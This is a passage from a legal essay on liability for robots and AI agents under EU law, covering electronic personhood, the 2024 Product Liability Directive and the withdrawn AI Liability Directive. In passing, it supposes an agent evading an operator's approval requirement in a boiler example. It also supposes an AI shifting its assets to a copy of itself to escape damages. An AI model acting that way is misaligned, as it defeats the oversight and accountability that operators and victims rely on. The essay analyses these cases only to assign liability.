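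Wagner would keep fault liability for operators rather than make it strict, and under that rule a court could still find the housing company careless for giving an agent unsupervised control of boilers in winter. If the company had required approval and the agent had evaded the requirement, the developer would probably be the cheapest cost avoider, because it can correct that behaviour for every customer at once. Good logs of instructions, permissions and actions would help a court tell these cases apart.

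Much of the harm from agents will be purely financial, such as the cost of a badly chosen contract. Wagner opposes extending product liability to such losses, so his main remedy would not apply even when the developer was clearly the cheapest cost avoider.

Legal scholars have recently disagreed about how far existing categories can handle agents. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, start from the legal distinction between subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which do not. When an object causes harm, courts look for a responsible subject behind it. This works best if the object is predictable and under someone's control. Alexander and colleagues think courts may be able to handle today's liability cases this way, but that treating some future AI systems as objects could make the law incoherent. Henderson has more confidence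 in negligence and product liability, which have often adapted to new technologies. The boiler case supports Henderson, since in every version a human organisation could have prevented the flood cheaply.

### The electronic person

Another response to systems with several makers is to make the robot itself the defendant. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of electronic persons responsible for the damage they cause. Wagner calls such a robot an "ePerson". He discussed the idea in *Robot, Inc* (2019), an article on personhood for autonomous systems, and in 2022 he still considered it science fiction for the time being.

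Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, distinguish giving AI legal personality because of what it is, for example because it can suffer, from giving it because it would be useful to humans. Wagner considers only usefulness. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, so in his view a robot's intelligence does not settle whether it should be a legal person. For him, that depends on how legal personality would change the incentives of the people behind the robot.

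A robot owns nothing, so a judgment against it is worthless unless somebody else provides the money. The threat of damages might make a human driver more careful, but it does not have that effect on a robot. If the robot replaced its manufacturer and operator as the defendant, they would escape liability and the victim would bear the loss. Company law similarly protects shareholders, but a company's managers can respond to the threat of losing its assets.

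The law could require the robot to have capital or insurance. The manufacturer or operator would then pay for it, and the electronic person would be what Wagner calls a "mere conduit" for costs that they could have borne directly. The manufacturer or operator would also remain protected from any loss above the required amount.

Too little insurance would weaken incentives just as too few assets do. If the delivery robot from the earlier example has to carry only €30,000 of cover, better software, which cuts the annual chance of an injury from 1% to 0.4%, reduces the insurer's expected payments by

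(0.01 − 0.004) × €30,000 = €180

so nobody will pay the €200 it costs, and the victim of a €100,000 injury has to bear €70,000. The software becomes worth buying only if the required cover exceeds about €33,000. If there is a good reason to limit liability, Wagner would prefer an explicit cap, which legislators could debate openly.

A legislature can weaken incentives in this way without creating a new legal person. A blog post, *A Liability-Based Regulatory Framework for Vehicle Automation Technology* (2023), criticises US states for making a computer responsible for safety when it is not a legal person. A victim cannot sue the computer, so such a law is dangerous unless it also makes a company liable.

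The one advantage Wagner grants the electronic person is that, in an open system, it could give victims a single defendant, or "one-stop shop". The robot's insurer would pay the child's family and then try to recover the money from the chassis maker, the software firm or the restaurant. The insurer would bear the cost of investigating what went wrong and the risk that the cause is never found.

But a legislature could achieve this without making the robot a person. It could require insurance for every robot and let victims claim directly from the insurer. A registration number on the robot would identify the policy. Legal personality adds little to this arrangement, so Wagner's concession amounts to an argument for compulsory insurance of open systems.

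### Software agents as assistants

Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, objects to treating autonomous software only as a product. In *Digital Personhood* (2018), he argues that people already attribute decisions to software agents and that these agents have become non-human members of society. He identifies three risks: agents make their own decisions, humans and agents act together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, and connected computer systems cause harm together.

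Teubner does not propose full legal personality for all of these cases. When an agent makes its own decisions, he would treat it as an assistant, making the business that uses it liable for its wrongful decisions much as an employer is liable for an employee's. In later work with Anna Beckers, he proposed a one-stop shop for harm that humans and machines cause together, with the companies involved dividing the cost afterward.

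The boiler case shows the appeal of the assistant rule. In many legal systems, the housing company would have had to pay if a human caretaker had carelessly switched off the heating. If software makes the same mistake, the company may owe nothing unless it was careless itself. The developer may also owe nothing if its agents are safe enough overall to pass a fleet test. The company could then reduce its liability by replacing the caretaker with an agent that makes just as many mistakes.

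Wagner's combination of product liability and operator fault leaves this gap open. Strict manufacturer liability would close it for physical damage. Teubner's rule would close it by making the operator pay, which is useful if the operator chooses the agent's tasks and permissions but less useful for a sealed product. Teubner's rule also brings back the problem of defining a mistake, because a court that asks whether a human assistant would have been liable for the same decision is close to applying the human-driver test that Wagner rejects.

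### AIs that respond to legal incentives

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein challenge the assumption that AI cannot respond to liability. They argue that advanced AIs that pursue goals and plan ahead should have rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. An AI that could earn and keep money would have something to lose, so the threat of damages could influence its behaviour.

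If such systems exist, two of Wagner's objections to the electronic person become weaker, because the robot would have assets and a reason to protect them. However, an AI with few assets would have too little to lose, just like an undercapitalised operator. Damages would also not deter an AI whose goals did not depend on money, or one that could move its assets to a copy of itself before a judgment. Alexander and colleagues would consider personhood only for AI systems that are advanced enough and distinct enough as individuals, which might exclude an agent running as thousands of identical copies.

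Even if a robot feared having to pay damages, holding it liable would not be a good substitute for holding its manufacturer liable. The manufacturer decides how to train the robot, including how much the robot cares about losing money, and has less reason to train it well if the robot alone pays. Employment law offers a better model, since an injured person can often claim from both the employee and the employer. Salib and Goldstein's argument may eventually justify adding the robot as a defendant, but it does not justify releasing the companies behind the robot from liability.

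## Wagner's verdict on the EU proposals and the law that followed

In 2019 Wagner advised lawmakers to wait before rewriting liability law for robots, but three years later he supported a complete revision of the 1985 Directive. He still saw some merit in letting courts extend the old rules case by case, because a legislature can easily go too far. But courts would have needed more time, leaving companies and victims uncertain in the meantime. The Commission's product liability proposal also fit his main argument because it tightened manufacturers' liability, while the Parliament's 2020 draft had concentrated on operators.

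The EU adopted the revision in October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive). The table compares Wagner's 2022 positions with the official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024).

| Issue | Wagner in 2022 | 2024 Directive | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Treat it as a product | Article 4(1) does so | Yes |
| Defects arising after sale | Hold manufacturers responsible for updates | Article 11(2) does so | Yes |
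| Disclosure of evidence | Support | Article 9 | Yes |
| Basic presumptions of defect and causation | Support | Article 10(2) and (3) | Yes |
| Caps on damages | Abolish them | Article 15 forbids them | Yes |
| Open-source software | Exempt it explicitly | Article 2(2) exempts non-commercial supply | Yes |
| Bespoke software | Leave it out for now | Article 4(1) covers all software | No |
| Commercial property | Cover it | Article 6(1)(b) excludes purely professional property | No |
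| Commercial data | Cover them | Article 6(1)(c) excludes them | No |
| Presumption for complex cases | Drop it | Article 10(4) keeps it | No |

The final law kept everything he had praised, but of the five main changes he wanted, it made only the open-source exemption.

### Software and open source

The German version of the 1985 Directive defined a product as a movable thing, and in German law a thing is a physical object. This caused little trouble for software built into a car, because defective software made the car itself defective. It was less clear whether software sold separately was a product, and the EU's Court of Justice added to the doubt in *Krone*, when it held that incorrect health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product.

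Article 4(1) now lists software as a product. According to recital 13, this includes software that runs in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. (Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, guide courts but create no rules of their own.) Under the same recital, information is still not a product. This distinction will be hard to apply to a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, because its answer is information but the program that produced it is a product.

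The Commission had mentioned open-source software only in a recital. Wagner doubted that this would protect a volunteer whose code ended up in a commercial product, since the volunteer could be liable as the manufacturer of a component. Article 2(2) solves the problem by exempting open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a robot company builds a volunteer's obstacle detector into its robots, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in it. This fits Wagner's theory well, because the company chose the code and could have tested it.

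Wagner suggested, more tentatively, that it might be better to apply product liability only to standard software at first and treat a program written to one customer's specifications as a service. Although that customer can negotiate over safety, a courier hit by the customer's warehouse robot cannot. If liability is supposed to make developers consider harm to strangers, the number of customers shouldn't matter, so the EU was probably right to cover both standard and bespoke software.

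### Defects that appear after sale

Under the 1985 Directive, manufacturers can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product into circulation. Article 11(2) of the 2024 Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected digital service or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates.

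Wagner read the proposal as creating a duty to update and noted that it set no time limit. Under Recital 51 of the final text, the Directive imposes no such duty. The difference matters less than it seems, because a manufacturer can still be liable for harm caused by a missing update. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a manufacturer discovers a flaw three years after selling its robots, and that a €1 million update would prevent €3 million of harm. It does not have to release the update, but if the robots are defective without it, the manufacturer has to pay the €3 million. This liability generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, when victims lose their claims.

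The control condition gives manufacturers an incentive to give up the ability to update their robots. A manufacturer that does so may regain its defence against defects that arise later, and part of its defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge. The period for assessing that knowledge continues after the sale for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Courts could counter the incentive by treating a connected robot that nobody can update as defective from the start.

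Under Article 7(2)(c) of the text, courts must also consider the effects of a robot's learning after sale. Under recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Taken alone, the recital comes close to strict liability, but a victim must still prove a defect.

Wagner also feared that the proposal could cover large numbers of ordinary users, because it treated anyone who substantially modified a product after sale as its manufacturer. Article 8(2) now applies only if the person then supplies the modified product or puts it into service, and the definitions limit both to commercial activity. The rule therefore doesn't cover a hobbyist who reprograms a lawnmower at home, but it may cover a restaurant that removes the speed limit from its delivery robot.

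### Proving a defect

A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car usually has no access to the car's software. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Wagner considered this a fair balance and dismissed fears of American-style litigation, partly because the losing side in Europe normally pays the winner's costs.

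Philipp Hacker, professor of law and ethics of the digital society at the European New School of Digital Studies, was less confident. In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022), he pointed out that a manufacturer could comply by handing over huge amounts of inconclusive data, which the victim would need expensive experts to analyse. The final text partly meets this objection. Courts can require the manufacturer to present evidence in an easily understandable form, and recital 42 extends disclosure to documents that the manufacturer has to compile for the purpose. Victims will often still need an expert, and the Directive does not fund one.

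Article 10(2) requires courts to presume a defect in three situations: the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, or an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Article 10(3) requires courts to presume causation too if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

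Wagner thought these rules were enough and wanted to delete a further presumption for technically complex cases. If a product has not malfunctioned or broken any rule, and the manufacturer has disclosed everything, he saw no basis for presuming a defect that the claimant still cannot prove.

A fleet's accident record could provide evidence of a defect. Suppose one maker's cars hit pedestrians three times as often as similar cars on the same roads. A single late stop in the rain is not an obvious malfunction, and no expert can find its cause among millions of learned parameters. Article 7(3) prevents a court from calling the cars defective merely because better ones exist, but such a large gap suggests that the maker missed a reasonable improvement. Hacker's analysis identifies a similar problem with systems that produce a number on a continuous scale, where an error is much harder to show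 than when a system mistakes one person for another. An insulin pump, for example, could injure a patient through a dosing error that is hard to prove.

Article 10(4) of the 2024 Directive keeps the presumption but improves the drafting. The Commission's version required the claimant to show that the product "contributed" to the damage, and Wagner objected that this already amounted to proving causation. The final version drops the phrase. A claimant who faces excessive difficulties despite disclosure need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

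Wagner would have called this a lower standard of proof rather than a presumption. Recital 48 supports his description by contrasting the rule with national standards that often demand a high degree of probability. If "likely" means more likely than not, as Wagner suggested, a claimant whose evidence makes a defect 60% probable could win under Article 10(4) but would lose under a national standard that demands near certainty.

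### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The Commission's second proposal, a directive, covered only fault-based claims involving AI systems. It would have helped claimants with evidence, while national law would still have determined who was liable and for how much. Like the product liability proposal, it included a right to disclosure, and courts would have presumed fault if a defendant refused to disclose. But this right applied only to high-risk systems as defined in the AI Act, the EU's AI safety law, which was then still a draft.

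Its presumption of causation was narrower than the name suggests. Hacker uses the example of a system that wrongly identifies a Ms Smith in a bank robbery. Suppose the developer had trained it on unrepresentative photographs, in breach of the AI Act, and she lost her job after a wrongful arrest. Under fault liability, she would have to prove a chain of facts:

breach of duty → wrong identification → harm

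The presumption covered only the causal link between the developer's breach and the system's output. Ms Smith still had to prove the breach, unless the court presumed it because the developer had withheld evidence, and she had to prove that the wrong identification caused her harm. The breached duty had to be meant to prevent this kind of harm, and it had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. If all this was established, the developer had to show that its poor training data had not caused the error. Hacker argued that the developer should not be able to do this merely by pointing out that every model makes mistakes.

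For developers of high-risk systems, only breaches of certain AI Act duties could trigger the presumption, including those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. Wagner found it odd to restrict the list for the most dangerous systems, though he thought the accuracy and robustness duties were broad enough to cover most careless conduct. For other AI systems, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link.

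He concluded that the second directive would add very little for victims of physical harm. The "provider" of an AI system in that proposal was essentially the "manufacturer" in the product liability proposal. A victim suing for personal injury or damage to private property could therefore already rely on disclosure and presumptions under product liability law. Operators had so few duties under the AI Act that a presumption about breaches would rarely matter. An operator that did something more drastic, such as overriding the safety functions, could count as a manufacturer under the product liability proposal.

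This left harm to personality rights, such as privacy, reputation and dignity, outside product liability. It also left out pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from an injury or damaged property, as when a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan. Damage to commercial property was not covered either, although Wagner omits it from his final summary of what the second directive was needed for.

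### A private car and a delivery van

Wagner illustrates the property gap with an autonomous car whose accident damages a private car and a commercially used van. The private car's owner can use EU product liability law, but the van's owner has to rely on national tort law, which may provide neither disclosure nor presumptions. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have supplied both, but only if the fault lay in the AI system rather than, say, the brakes.

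The distinction weakens the manufacturer's incentive to prevent the accident. Suppose each vehicle suffers €20,000 of damage and the software was defective. With disclosure and presumptions, an owner has an 80% chance of proving this, and without them 30%. These numbers are illustrative. The manufacturer then expects to pay

0.8 × €20,000 + 0.3 × €20,000 = €22,000

for an accident that costs €40,000. If better software would have prevented it for €25,000, the manufacturer saves money by leaving the software as it is. Had both owners had the same help with evidence, it would have expected to pay €32,000 and would have improved the software.

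In Germany the van owner can claim from the insurer of the autonomous car's keeper without proving a defect. The insurer must then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Article 5(2) of the 2024 Directive lets an insurer take over a victim's claim, but only for damage that the Directive covers. The insurer therefore has a good claim against the manufacturer for the private car but a weaker one for the van, which makes recourse less effective.

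Wagner traces the exclusion to the 1985 Directive's origins in consumer protection. He thinks the reasons for encouraging precautions and compensating victims apply equally to a van. The final text is only slightly closer to his position. It covers the van driver's injuries and property used both privately and professionally, but not a van used only for work.

The final text moved away from Wagner's position on data. The proposal excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes, whereas Article 6(1)(c) excludes data with any professional use. If a defective update wipes a freelance designer's computer, the designer can claim for the cost of recovering family photographs but not client files. Wagner had pointed out that most of the financial loss involves commercial data. Recital 22 explains the exclusion by the risk of too many lawsuits, which is a weak reason if the lawsuits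 reflect real harm. A better defence is that businesses can often deal with data loss in their contracts with software suppliers, whereas a van owner has no such option with the maker of a car that hits the van.

### Hacker's criticism

Hacker agrees with Wagner that a design defect is in substance a breach of duty. But while Wagner concluded that the second directive was largely unnecessary, Hacker called the package "half-hearted" and concluded that the EU should replace both proposals with a single regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

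Hacker would make companies that develop or professionally use certain high-risk systems strictly liable, with a cap on damages, if those systems should not harm anyone when they work properly. Examples are self-driving cars and medical AI. Even a perfect credit scoring or recruitment system must reject some applicants, so for these Hacker proposes a presumption of defect or fault, which the company could rebut by showing that its system worked properly. Small companies would also face only presumptions for their first three years on the market.

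Wagner and Hacker disagree most clearly about financial loss. Hacker notes that high-risk systems used in hiring, lending and insurance mainly cause this kind of harm, so a product liability law that excludes it fails where people need it most. Wagner had already rejected strict liability for such losses as unacceptable in 2022, quoting the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's warning that careless accountants could become liable to an unlimited number of people for unlimited amounts.

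Cardozo's warning applies poorly to a lending system, because the bank knows who applied. A stronger economic reason for caution is that one person's financial loss may be another's gain. Suppose faulty software gives a job to Ben instead of Anna, and the job is worth €10,000 to her and €9,000 to him. Anna loses €10,000, but together they lose only €1,000. Making the developer pay €10,000 could discourage the use of software that is better overall than the recruiters it replaces. But if the software repeatedly rejects qualified women, this calculation omits the wrong done to them and the wider effects of excluding them.

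Wagner doubted that software discriminates more than human decision makers, whose biases often go unnoticed. He also argued that unequal treatment violates personality rights only if it insults or demeans the victim, and that product liability does not allow the balancing of interests these cases require. But he thought that the AI Act and existing anti-discrimination law might justify broader claims under national law, and that the proposed AI Liability Directive "could do some good" here.

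Hidden bias is a good argument for disclosure, whether the decision maker is a person or a program. A rejected applicant can rarely discover how a system treats other applicants, while the company can test it on thousands of them. Hacker's presumption would give the company a reason to run these tests and keep the results. Hacker also accepts that strict liability is wrong for recruitment and credit scoring, so in practice Hacker and Wagner disagree mostly about who should have to prove what. In the final text, recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination as independent grounds for product liability, as Wagner wanted.

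### Withdrawal

The proposed AI Liability Directive made little progress. Hacker (2023) already described it as stalled in *The European AI Liability Directives*, a short version of the paper for an Oxford law blog. According to *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, in July 2024 the Commission sent lawmakers an updated version that matched the final AI Act and gave companies that deploy AI more responsibility.

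Seven months later, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, in the work programme it adopted on 11 February 2025 (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* quotes the Commission's reason, that it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission promised to assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the file, called the planned withdrawal a "strategic mistake", according to Kroet (2025) in Euronews.

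The announcement came shortly after a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit. Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025) reports that the Commission confirmed the withdrawal at the end of July. By then Tiemo Wölken, a German member of the European Parliament, had sued for access to the Commission's documents on the decision.

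Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, gave the further reason that member states would have applied the directive differently. This criticism is fair, because the proposal left fault and damages to national law and let states adopt rules more favourable to victims. It is also an argument for the single regulation that Hacker wanted.

Supporters of a separate AI liability law make two different arguments. The first is that product liability law leaves gaps. Voss acknowledged in 2024 that the two laws overlapped but thought there were enough "loopholes" to justify continuing with the separate one. The second is that making claims easier to prove is not enough. The Parliament's study of July 2025, for example, discusses strict liability with a single defendant for victims to sue.

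Wagner's analysis supports only the first case, and only in part. It would justify a short law extending disclosure and the basic presumptions to cover both harm to personality rights and the financial losses that national law already compensates. For the van, removing the exclusion from the 2024 Directive would be simpler. Wagner had feared that a second directive would bring back strict liability for operators, because the proposal required the Commission to reconsider that option after five years. Withdrawing the proposal also removed that requirement.

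### The deadline of 9 December 2026

The 2024 Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a state is late, victims there cannot sue a manufacturer under the Directive itself, because a directive binds states, not private companies. They have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the wording of the national law allows.

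Germany has to abolish its €85 million cap on product liability for products covered by the new rules. Article 3 bars member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than the Directive's unless the Directive allows it, so Germany cannot exempt bespoke software or drop the presumption for complex cases. But the Directive doesn't cover purely commercial property, so a national legislature could probably give owners of commercial vans the same help with evidence.

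The new rules originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules continued to apply to those placed on the market before that date. Products placed on the market on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May by changing the starting point to "after 8 December 2026".

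Cars and robots already on the market will remain under the 1985 Directive, so for years two victims of the same model may have different rights depending on when the manufacturer first sold the machine that hit them. A major software update could bring an older machine under the new rules, because recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, an update counts as substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and changes or increases the danger. A manufacturer that planned from the start to add self-driving software later could therefore argue that its older cars still fall under the 1985 Directive.
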